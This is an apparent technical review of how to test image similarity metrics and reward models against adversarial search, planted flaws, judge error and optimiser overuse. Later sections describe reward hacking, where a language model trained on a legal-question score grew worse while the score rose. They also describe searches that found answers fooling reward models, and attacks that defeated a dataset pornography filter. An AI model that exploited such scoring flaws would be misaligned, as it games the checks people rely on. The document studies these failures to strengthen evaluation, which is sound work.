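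The method tests only relative sensitivity. A metric that reacts ten times too strongly to everything gets the same score, because the ratio of its thresholds stays the same. The method also doesn't test the directions between the two extremes.

Testing many models this way requires two changes per model. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, reduce this to two changes for the whole set. If d_n(u) is model n's sensitivity to the change u, they choose the pair u and v for which

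$$\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}$$

varies most from model to model. People's thresholds for u and v then show which models are closest to human vision. The tester can discard the others and repeat. If each round removes half the models, 64 models need 12 changes instead of 128.

The paper demonstrates the method on networks. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet, the network used in one version of LPIPS, reacted more to changes in textured areas, while ResNet50, a newer classifier, reacted more to changes in smooth ones. The paper doesn't measure human thresholds, which would show whether either network's sensitivity matches people's.

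Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured human thresholds along many more directions in a single experiment. During the experiment, they altered photographs along the main directions in which natural photographs differ at three stages of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Eight people did 1,350 ABX trials each, looking slightly away from the pictures. The program made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake.

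Kamao and colleagues found that people needed the largest changes to notice them along directions from the network's first stage, whether the change was measured by pixel contrast, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS. They conclude that the network matches human vision worst at that stage. The eigen-distortion experiment had seemed to show the opposite, since VGG's early layers predicted human thresholds better than its deep layers did.

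The two results are compatible. Kamao and colleagues tested only changes that the network reacts to, so a high human threshold points to excess sensitivity. In VGG, too, the changes that a layer reacts to most became easier for people to see with depth. However, the changes it reacts to least also generally became easier to see, which is a sign of excess invariance and made the deep layers worse overall. Early layers seem to keep detail that people miss, while deep layers seem to discard detail that people see. This is only a plausible reading, because the networks and methods differ.

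### Certificates in place of a search

A metric's apparent resistance depends on the attack used to test it. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested their own metric, LipSim, by changing each colour value by up to about 8 levels. It agreed with judges on 75% of triplets under one attack and on 15% under a stronger one. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can reverse a ranking.

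The proof needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the metric's features can move. If ‖δ‖ is the size of a change to the image (the square root of the summed squared changes to its colour values), then

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert\le L\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

Suppose the metric is the straight-line distance between features. Altering the reference can then raise one candidate's distance by at most L‖δ‖ and lower the other's by the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖, so the ranking cannot reverse while

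$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{\text{gap}}{2L}.$$

With distances of 0.3 and 0.5 and L = 1, every change smaller than 0.1 is safe. If the attacker alters one candidate instead, only one distance changes, so the limit doubles to 0.2.

For this to be useful, L must be small and known, which it isn't for most networks. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. They trained it to imitate DreamSim's features and then fitted it to NIGHTS. LipSim scales its features to length one and uses the distance d(x, y) = 1 − f(x)·f(y), which gives a slightly better limit. If x₁ is the closer candidate and x₀ the other, the gap is

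$$M=d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)=f(x)\cdot\left(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\right).$$

A change δ to the reference moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so it lowers M by at most ‖δ‖ × ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖. The ranking therefore holds for every change smaller than

$$\frac{M}{\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_0)\rVert}.$$

This certificate covers only changes to the reference. The next table gives LipSim's ordinary and certified accuracy on NIGHTS. Certified accuracy is the share of triplets on which LipSim agrees with the judges and provably would still agree after any change up to the stated size, measured in brightness levels.

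| LipSim version | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, size 36 | Certified, size 72 | Certified, size 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for a small gap | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| Trained for a large gap | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

DreamSim's ordinary accuracy is 96.2%, so the certificate lowers accuracy by more than ten points. The changes it covers are also very small. A change of size 36 is enough to move 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture by one level each. For comparison, Ghildyal and Liu's main attack reversed LPIPS's correct rankings with changes of average size 144, on much smaller pictures.

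A ranking that can't be certified may still resist every attack. At size 108, the first version has a certified accuracy of 11%, but an attack of size 128 lowered its accuracy only to 83%. Its true worst-case accuracy at size 108 could be anywhere from 11% to 86%. Croce and colleagues' metrics have no certificate, but they resisted attacks better than LipSim and had higher ordinary accuracy. A user would probably choose one of them unless they needed proof, which would mean accepting LipSim's lower accuracy.

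A certificate also doesn't show that the original ranking was right. The colour metric from earlier, which measures |c − c′| when people care only about shape, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For example, if the reference has shape and colour (0.2, 0.2), candidate A is at (0.2, 0.9) and candidate B is at (0.9, 0.2), people choose A because it has the same shape as the reference. The metric ranks B as more similar, since B's distance is 0 and A's is 0.7. The certificate then guarantees that no change to the reference smaller than 0.35 will alter this wrong ranking.

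A Lipschitz constant also does not limit excess invariance, since it sets a maximum on how much the metric may react to a change but no minimum. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would have a constant of 0, the best possible. An optimiser that alters an image over thousands of steps will soon move it beyond the range that any of these certificates cover.

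## What an empty search shows, and when judges cannot settle a pair

For changes too large for a certificate to cover, a tester has to rely on a search. If the search finds nothing, the tester cannot tell from that result whether the metric has no errors of the kind they looked for or the search was too weak to find them.

### How a search misses errors that exist

An optimiser can stop at a local optimum, so Wang and Simoncelli trusted a visible difference between their images but not the absence of one. Restarting the search from other points helps. If each run has a 10% chance of finding an error, 30 independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

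More runs don't help if the metric's gradient is useless. If a metric rounds its distances to one decimal place, for example, a tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves the distance unchanged. The gradient is then zero and the program has no direction to follow, even though a larger change might reverse a ranking. Developers often cause this kind of problem unintentionally. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that ordinary attacks could not use. Attacks designed to work around the problem got past such defences.

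The search may also cover too small a space. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained a CLIP metric only against attacks that limited the change to each colour value. It ranked 26.8% of BAPPS triplets correctly under such attacks, but 15.8% when the attacks instead limited the total size of the change, which allows large changes to a few values.

### Planting flaws to test the search

One way to measure a search's strength is to test whether it finds an error that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022).

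1. Take an image and the largest change that the search may make to it.
2. Generate many random altered versions well inside that limit, and one or more exactly at the limit.
3. Keep the classifier's network but replace its last step with a new one, trained to put the original and the mildly altered versions in one category and the versions at the limit in another.
4. If the new step separates them perfectly, run the search on this modified classifier. Every version at the limit is now an error within the search's reach.
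5. Repeat for many images and count how often the search finds an error.

A tester could adapt this to a metric by making a copy that keeps the feature network but replaces the step that turns features into a distance. The new step would give a large distance for one barely visible change. To plant excess invariance in a metric like LPIPS, the tester could set some channel weights to zero. A good search should then find images that differ visibly in whatever those channels detect.

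Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test to the searches behind 13 published defences and required success on 95% of images. Eleven of the searches failed. One found the planted errors only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal settings change during the search. After the researchers fixed the bug and allowed 75 steps instead of 20, the search found every planted error. On the real classifier, it lowered accuracy under attack from the published 60% to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject altered images, but its developers had tested it with a search that ignored the detector. A search that accounted for the detector lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

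Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the search worked but its users gave it the wrong target labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test missed this problem because the modified classifiers never misjudge the original image. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with planted errors that are very hard to find and making them easier until the search finds nearly all of them. If random guessing then does almost as well, the search is probably weak.

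A low score on the test is a reason to doubt a search's result only when the search finds nothing. For four of the defences, the improved searches still failed the test but broke the defences anyway.

### Varying the budget and the method

A simpler check is to allow larger changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to confirm that a search succeeds more often as the permitted change grows, and to plot the success rate against the size of that change. With no limit, the search can turn one picture into another, so it should be able to reverse any ranking, and it is faulty if it can't.

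Croce and colleagues ran three checks of this kind on their metrics. Extra attack steps hardly lowered accuracy further, a search that used only the metric's scores, without gradients, did no better than the main attack, and large enough changes brought accuracy down to zero. These results make their robustness figures more credible but don't prove that no stronger attack exists. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to researchers treating five common warning signs of useless gradients as a conclusive test, because useless gradients don't always produce those signs.

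Different search methods can give very different results. On one of the 13 defences, accuracy under attack was 32%, 8% or 0.7%, depending on the search. The strongest search, which gave the 0.7% figure, had already done best on the planted errors. It still found them when Zimmermann and colleagues made them harder to find, while the other two searches began to miss them.

R-LPIPS, the adversarially trained version of LPIPS, withstood a weak search but not a stronger one. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) altered the candidates in BAPPS triplets by up to 8 levels per colour value, and the metric still scored 54–75%, depending on the type of triplet. When Croce and colleagues attacked it in 2025 with changes limited to half that size, it ranked only 7% of triplets correctly.

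The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 attack altered the reference instead of the candidates, and the 2023 score counted the share of judges who agreed with the metric. Judges are often divided, so even a metric that always matched the minority would score about 20% by that count. But R-LPIPS scored far above 20%, so the difference in scoring can't explain most of the gap.

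The 2023 results suggest that a search can understate a metric's weakness. Altering one candidate lowered ordinary LPIPS's score on basic distortions only from 75% to 64%, although an attack by Ghildyal and Liu, with about half the permitted change, had reversed 78% of its correct rankings on clear-cut triplets. A metric already known to be fragile can therefore be used in place of a planted flaw to test a search. If the search barely lowers that metric's score, it is probably too weak to show that another metric is robust.

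An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. Croce and colleagues attacked the pornography filter used by the makers of LAION, a large public image dataset. The filter still caught 28% of the pornographic images when the attackers had access only to the underlying network, but it caught none when they also had access to the filter's final step.

### Why a full score gives no bound

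A search can find every planted flaw and still miss all the natural ones. Suppose a tester is checking the earlier metric, which measures colour when people care about shape, but searches only items whose shape and colour are equal. The tester plants flaws by making copies of the metric that each misjudge one pair of these items. The search checks every pair, so it finds every planted flaw. It finds nothing wrong with the real metric, however, because all of that metric's errors involve items whose shape and colour differ.

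How much an empty search should reassure a tester depends on the chance s that it would find a natural error if the metric had one. If the tester starts with a probability p that the metric has such an error, then after an empty search the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

If p is 50% before the search, an empty search with s = 95% lowers it to about 5%. An empty search with s = 4% lowers it only to 49%, so the tester learns almost nothing.

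The score on planted flaws is a good estimate of s only if natural errors are about as easy to find as planted ones. The tester can't check this without already knowing the natural errors. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a search is strong enough.

### False finds

A search can also report errors that don't exist, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 pairs, the metric is wrong on 0.1% of them, and a single judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The metric is then wrong on 10 pairs, and the judge will report about 9.5 of them. The judge will also wrongly report 5% of the other 9,990 pairs, or about 500, so only about one in 54 reported errors is real.

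With five independent judges per pair, a majority is wrong with probability

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.00116,$$

which leaves about 12 false finds. But this takes 50,000 judgments, most of them on pairs that nobody had any reason to doubt. It is cheaper to use one judge for every pair and a panel for the pairs that this judge reports.

| Procedure | Judgments | Real disagreements reported | False ones reported |
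|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per pair | 10,000 | 9.5 | 500 |
| Majority of five on every pair | 50,000 | 10 | 12 |
| One judge, then four more on reported pairs, counting all five votes | about 12,000 | 9.5 | 7 |
| One judge, then five fresh judges on reported pairs, counting only their votes | about 12,500 | 9.5 | 0.6 |

The last two procedures take nearly the same effort, but counting the first vote produces twelve times as many false finds. Every false find is on the list because the first judge got it wrong, so if that vote counts, only two of the other four judges need to make the same mistake to give it a majority. A tester should therefore have fresh judges review every found pair and ignore the first vote.

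The same problem arises when people do the searching. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write sentences that would fool a language model. The model had to decide whether each sentence followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. It disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the sentences. Two other people checked each of these cases, with a third to break ties, and confirmed the writer's answer in only about half of them (9.5% of all sentences).

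The share of false finds grew when the model improved. The checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, which used a stronger model. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of sentences to 8.1%, but unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.4% to 8.5%. Improving the model reduces its errors but doesn't stop the people testing it from making mistakes or writing ambiguous sentences.

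*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) also counts claimed and confirmed errors separately, for a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers reran the model on a sample of questions where all the human answers agreed. The model got almost none of them right, so the errors were repeatable.

### When judges make the same mistake

Adding judges removes only the errors that judges make independently. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that altered images can push many people's judgments in the same direction. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. A program had altered one version to make neural networks find it more like a cat, and the other to make them find it more like something else, such as a truck.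 People could take as long as they wanted to choose the version that looked more like a cat.

When the program changed each colour value by at most 2 of the 255 levels, people's choices matched the networks' direction 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the images matched it 85% of the time. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. Some images also swayed separate groups of people in the same way, so a new panel might repeat the first panel's mistake.

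A shift of two percentage points hardly weakens the assumption that a very faint change does not affect human judgments. The shift matters only for triplets on which people were already almost evenly divided. When people named what a single altered image showed, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16 levels.

A large panel's majority vote can make a nearly even split look like clear agreement. If 52% of people would choose one image, a majority of five will choose it about 54% of the time, but a majority of 10,000 will choose it almost every time. The tester should therefore report the size of the majority as well as the winning image.

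### What people and metrics make of altered photographs

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of photographs that six attacks had altered to fool an image classifier. The attacks had no limit on how far they could change each pixel. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models, a common type of image generator. The 346 participants each saw 50 real and 50 altered photographs one at a time and rated them from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

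Fazlija and colleagues first screened out unsuitable judges. Of 128 people invited to the first study, 74 provided usable ratings. Seventeen failed a colour-vision test after reporting normal colour vision, although inattention probably caused some failures in these tests.

Showing that people can't see an alteration raises the same difficulty as an empty search. A study that finds no significant difference between real and altered images may have been too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore required evidence that the average ratings differed by less than 0.2 points. None of the six attacks met this standard, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points.

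They also computed 15 image metrics, including LPIPS, SSIM and PieAPP, between each altered image and its original, and calculated each metric's rank correlation with the human ratings. The table gives the best of the 15 for each attack.

| Attack | Method | Average rating, real | Average rating, altered | Ratings per altered image (approx.) | Best metric's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
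| SemAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 9 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 3 | 0.17 |
| NCF | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2 | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2 | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 10 | 0.10 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 2 | 0.14 |

No metric tracked the human ratings across all six attacks. TOPIQ, a recent metric that was best for four of them, had a correlation of −0.06 for cAdv. Measures that compare whole collections of images did no better. An overall score that combined them with TOPIQ ranked NCF first, although people found NCF's changes the most obvious.

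Noise in the ratings explains some of the low correlations, since an average of two ratings is too unreliable for any metric to predict well. But the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each, and the best metric's correlation was still only 0.10.

The metrics also measured something different from what people judged. People judged whether a picture looked modified, without seeing the original, while the metrics measured its distance from the original. ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original. A metric that gave it a large distance would be right about similarity, even if the picture looked real. So the study is strong evidence against using these metrics to predict whether an image looks altered, but weaker evidence that they measure similarity poorly.

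### Does every pair have an answer?

Some images found by adversarial search are so strange that people may have no settled view of them. One position is that human judgments of these images are still informative. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict how a machine would label images made to fool it, including ones that looked like television static. If people's answers to strange images are this systematic, the intended metric may well extend to such images.

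The opposing position is that the experiment creates much of the agreement. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied widely between people and between images. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the possible answers and similar details, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that asking which omelette looks more like a cat seems nonsensical, and that people may interpret the question in different ways.

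The judges in both studies answered questions about labels. Similarity may be easier to judge because it doesn't require recognising anything. But observers in the 2008 MAD experiment, who judged quality with the original in view, still disagreed about the heavily distorted images.

Some disagreement between judges reflects lasting differences in how they see the same image, rather than noise. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated handwritten digits that neural networks found ambiguous, such as shapes between a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, and more than half of the 19,943 images drew varied answers. A model fitted partly to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers about five percentage points better than a model fitted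 to the whole group, and individual fitting improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) proposes that similar differences exist for facial expressions, after showing 1,678 generated images to 66 people.

If that is right, a pair can have a clear answer for each person and no single answer for everyone. The tester can check this by asking the same judges twice. Suppose ten judges split five to five. If they all give the same answers a week later, they are probably applying different standards, but if about half of them switch, they are probably guessing.

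An even split can still show that a metric is wrong. If 50 judges split 25 to 25 and a metric predicts that 95% of people will choose the first image, the metric is overconfident, whatever the reason for the split. A metric that puts the two images at nearly the same distance fits the judgments well. But if the split changes with the wording of the question or the answer choices, the tester has to decide which version's answers the metric should predict before using the pair to evaluate it.

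## Combining random tests and search before a metric is used

An adversarial search that finds no errors in the metric proves little, and one that does find errors may turn up pairs that no optimiser would ever produce. A developer who knows which optimiser will use the metric could instead run that optimiser, draw random pairs from its outputs and have people judge the pairs. For many projects this is probably the most useful single test.

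### Testing on the optimiser's own outputs

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a benchmark score may mislead when the outputs of the system in training differ substantially from the benchmark's pairs. Such a difference can matter even without optimisation. Wang and colleagues' metric TPIPS fell 2.8 points short of their figure for human agreement on their own test set. The gap was 10.0 points on the outputs of 17 graphics and image-editing programs not used in training the metric, although nobody had trained those programs to score well on TPIPS.

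Testing on an optimiser's outputs takes four steps.

1. Run the optimiser at several strengths, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, or save a generator at several points in its training.
2. At each strength, draw a few hundred outputs at random. Put each beside its reference and the output of an unoptimised system.
3. Ask judges which of the two outputs is closer to the reference, without telling them which is which.
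4. Plot the metric's disagreement rate against strength.

If the curve starts to climb, the developer can stop the optimiser before that point. A separate curve for the outputs that the metric scores best is also useful. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing average scores misses errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence the optimiser most.

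*Better Call Reward* (2026) includes a short curve of this kind for a language model trained on legal questions. The questions had known answers, so the test needed no judges.

| Training step (of 476) | Score the model was trained on | Correct answers out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 |

The decline was real, although the drop from 42 to 37 on 84 questions could by itself be chance. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

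According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all studies that plot such curves use a synthetic judge because human evaluation is too expensive and slow to follow training continuously. Similarity is easier to judge than a long written answer. Testing five strengths with 300 triplets each and five judges per triplet requires 7,500 judgments, or about six hours of work at three seconds each. Whole images take longer to judge than small patches, but this number of judgments is realistic, since the image-compression study *VLIC* (2025) collected 15,705 human comparisons for one of its datasets.

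### When the outputs are not enough

If the optimiser is fixed and the developer can run it beforehand, testing the metric on the optimiser's outputs may be enough. The test distribution is then the same as the distribution in use, so the density ratio is 1, and the rule of three applies directly if the outputs are independent.

The outputs of one trained generator aren't independent tests of the metric, though, because another training run may find a different error. If one run in 20 goes wrong, ten test runs will all miss the problem 60% of the time, however many pictures people judge from each.

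The test is also weak evidence of how the metric would perform under a stronger optimiser. By the worst-case formula for picking the best of n, a metric that errs on one random candidate in 10,000 would be expected to produce about 0.3 errors among 300 winners at n = 10, and about 29 at n = 1,000. A developer who tested only at n = 10 would probably have seen no errors.

An optimiser that keeps learning from the metric causes a similar problem because its later outputs will differ from those that people judged. Where failures are rare but serious, a test that finds none may not be enough, since an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows 1,000 errors in a million decisions.

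In these cases, a search can test outputs that the current optimiser does not produce. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on reward models for language models. For the first, they trained a language model to raise the target reward model's score, continued for three times as long as the training that gave the best results, and used the answers it then wrote. For the second, they trained a language model to write answers that the target scored highly and a second reward model scored as low as possible. In the following table, an attack succeeds if the target scores the resulting answer higher than another answer but human annotators prefer the other answer.

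| Target reward model | Answers from over-long training | Answers from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% |

In the search, the first model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, the second did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Four annotators judged about 50 cases per method, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

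Fixing these errors improved later training in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, described below. Without that result, someone who prefers to test on outputs could fairly object that the errors hardly matter, because the ordinary optimiser mostly didn't reach them.

### Judging more pairs where failure is likely

A tester who suspects where a metric fails can judge more pairs there and still estimate how common failures are. In the earlier example, this was done by weighting each distance band by its share of all pairs. The tester can also use a second metric to choose which pairs to judge.

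Suppose a photo library's metric and a rival metric reach different decisions about whether two pictures are duplicates on 1% of pairs. People judge 500 of those pairs and find that the library's metric is wrong on 100. They also judge 500 of the other 99% and find no errors. The estimated disagreement rate is

$$0.01\times\frac{100}{500}+0.99\times\frac{0}{500}=0.2\%.$$

Without the weights, 100 errors in 1,000 judged pairs would give an estimated error rate of 10%, which is fifty times too high. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that this selection bias occurs whenever a tester uses the model under test to choose the test data.

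A random test of 1,000 pairs would have included about ten pairs on which the metrics differ, and about two errors. The weighted test gives much better information about that 1%, but worse information about the rest. By the rule of three, 500 clean pairs leave room for errors on 0.6% of pairs elsewhere, three times the rate that the tester actually found. Other ways of dividing the 1,000 judgments give different results:

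| Judged where the metrics differ | Judged elsewhere | Error rate where they differ | Errors elsewhere, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (random test) | 990 | about 2 in 10, very uncertain | at most 0.3% |
| 100 | 900 | 20%, give or take 8 points | at most 0.33% |
| 500 | 500 | 20%, give or take 3.5 points | at most 0.6% |

The middle row looks like the best compromise for most purposes because it gives a usable error rate for the suspicious pairs and has almost no downside elsewhere.

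Only the pairs on which the two metrics differ matter for choosing between them, because on all other pairs they are right or wrong together. Exactly one metric is right on each of the 500 pairs where they differ. The library's metric is wrong on 100 of them and its rival on the other 400, which adds 0.8 percentage points to the rival's overall disagreement rate. The library's metric therefore has a disagreement rate 0.6 percentage points lower than its rival's, give or take 0.07, however the unjudged pairs would be judged.

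The same idea works when each pair has its own chance of selection. If pair i makes up a share p_i of all pairs and the tester picks it with probability q_i at each draw, the estimate from M judged pairs is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,e_i,$$

where e_i is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Every pair that occurs in use needs some chance of selection. A pair that a gradient search constructed has no known q_i, so it can prove that the metric fails but can't enter the estimate.

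Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a more refined version of these weights to test language models on text classification. A surrogate model that needed less compute predicted the answers, and the researchers preferentially labelled texts on which it disagreed with the tested model. This typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25–50% compared with random labelling. The surrogate could be ten times smaller than the tested model. A surrogate from a different model family worked particularly well on their hardest task, which mildly supports choosing a rival metric of a different design.

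The method failed in one case, when the surrogate was as large as the tested model and the dataset contained many wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 texts on which the tested model did worst and found that 75% were mislabeled. After they filtered out such texts, the method no longer failed.

In the photo library, one mistaken verdict among the 500 pairs from the 99% would raise the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%, but one among the suspicious pairs would change it by only 0.002 percentage points. Having a second panel check any error reported outside the suspicious pairs is therefore more urgent than assigning extra judges to the suspicious pairs.

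### Retraining on the pairs a search finds

After new judges confirm the errors a search found, the developer can add those pairs to the training data, retrain the metric and search again. The retrained metric also needs a test on random pairs not used in training, because fixing some errors may create others.

Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, tried this with a small network that rates an image's quality without using the undistorted original. They built a pool of 100,000 distorted photographs and ran a group maximum differentiation (MAD) competition between the network and nine metrics that do use the original. Each round selected up to 1,080 pairs, and 15 people rated the images. Wang and Ma retrained the network after the first and second rounds and kept the third for testing.

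| Images from | Network tested | Network's correlation with people | Best of the nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Before retraining | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| Second round | Retrained once | 0.818 | 0.730 |
| Third round | Retrained twice | 0.813 | 0.773 |

Each round used new images chosen against the current version of the network, so the rise from 0.633 to 0.818 compares scores on different images. Comparing the network with its nine rivals is more informative. It started below eight of them and finished above all nine on images selected to expose its errors as well as theirs.

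Some of the improvement extended to new images. The original network gave high scores to severely darkened photographs. After the first retraining, the score for one such photograph, which was not among the training images, fell from 57 to 36 on a 100-point scale.

On held-out images from TID2013, the network's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.822 to 0.805 after the first retraining, then rose to 0.828 after the second. Extra training on the old data alone raised it to 0.835. So the found pairs did no lasting harm there, but they didn't help either. The network's correlation with ratings of ordinary camera photographs, which it had never trained on, rose from 0.403 to 0.533 on one collection and from 0.575 to 0.633 on another. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training.

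To keep several rivals from exposing the same weakness repeatedly, Wang and Ma allowed each photograph at most twice and each distortion at most three times in each contest. The second retraining brought no visible gain, and most of the rivals did better on the third set of images than on the second. Wang and Ma took this as a sign that their network had begun to overfit the pairs found by the search, and they stopped retraining.

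Bukharin and colleagues reported similar results in 2025. They added about 1,000 answers from the search to a reward model's training data, retrained the model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed about the same, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. Adding many more of these answers made the language models trained using the reward model worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike.

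Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. This is the best evidence here that a search can find errors relevant to the real optimiser, although other AI models judged the improvement. Peak quality rose only slightly in a simulated version of the experiment. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

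If a search fails after retraining, the metric may only have become resistant to that particular search, so the next round should include a different one. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. A developer also can't expect to repeat the cycle indefinitely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes diminishing gains from repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback.

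The fresh random test should resemble the metric's actual use. When Croce and colleagues fitted an adversarially trained version of DINO, an image network, to the NIGHTS collection, its accuracy there rose from 90.9% to 95.0%. In their pornography filter, however, the fitted network recognised only 69.0% of harmless images, down from 80.2% before fitting.

Another way to repair a metric is to adjust it using the optimiser's results. *HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for holographic displays, whose laser light produces grainy speckle. Existing metrics gave good scores to holograms that looked bad, because optimisation produced patterns that were absent from the data used to develop the metrics. Chen and colleagues built a simple metric with 12 adjustable weights for colour and fineness of detail. They tried 1,300 settings of these weights, running the whole optimiser for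 each one and scoring the resulting holograms.

Human scoring would have taken an estimated 200 hours per participant, so an existing metric provided the scores instead. Errors in that metric could have carried over, but the tuning adjusted only 12 weights, so it probably had little room to exploit them. In a final test, viewers preferred the new metric's holograms to those of the next best alternative 68% of the time on average.

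### Which test for which use

If a metric will only measure images that nobody chose for their scores, the main requirement is a random test on those images, with extra judgments near any threshold. A published score from someone else's images is a poor substitute. In *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026) tested 73 quality metrics on enhanced underwater photographs, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five learned metrics scored 0.60 to 0.92 on their training data, but at most 0.31 on data from other laboratories.

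A metric meant only for measurement can also end up being optimised without anyone planning it. Researchers often rank underwater enhancement software by UCIQE, a hand-designed formula. Singh and colleagues applied a simple filter that increased saturation, sharpness and local contrast. In 95% of the scenes in one collection, the result got a higher UCIQE score than the enhancement people liked best. A software developer could therefore raise a UCIQE score by turning up the saturation, so a quick search with simple edits is worthwhile even when a metric is meant only for measurement.

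If a system picks the best of n candidates, the developer should have people judge the selected candidates at the planned n and at a much larger one. The results of this test don't carry over to training on the same metric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selecting outputs, training a model and revising its prompt, and shows with a small worked example that where a scoring error occurs changes which behaviour each method favours.

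A metric that will be used as a training objective needs the most work beforehand. A sensible order is to search for errors, repair the metric, train a few small generators on it, and then have people compare their outputs with those of a generator trained without it. People should also judge outputs at regular intervals during the full training run, because the generator keeps changing in response to the metric.

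Past inputs can't represent what people trying to fool the metric will do next. The developer has to search for inputs that fool the metric, with at least as much knowledge and computing power as an attacker might have, and search again after every repair. A random test is still necessary to show how the defence affects ordinary users. Croce and colleagues combined the LAION pornography filter with their own more robust one. Under one kind of attack, the LAION filter alone caught only 28% of pornographic images, while the combination caught 91%. Without an attack, the share of harmless images that passed fell from 98.2% to 89.6%. At that rate, a dataset with a billion harmless images would lose about 86 million more of them.
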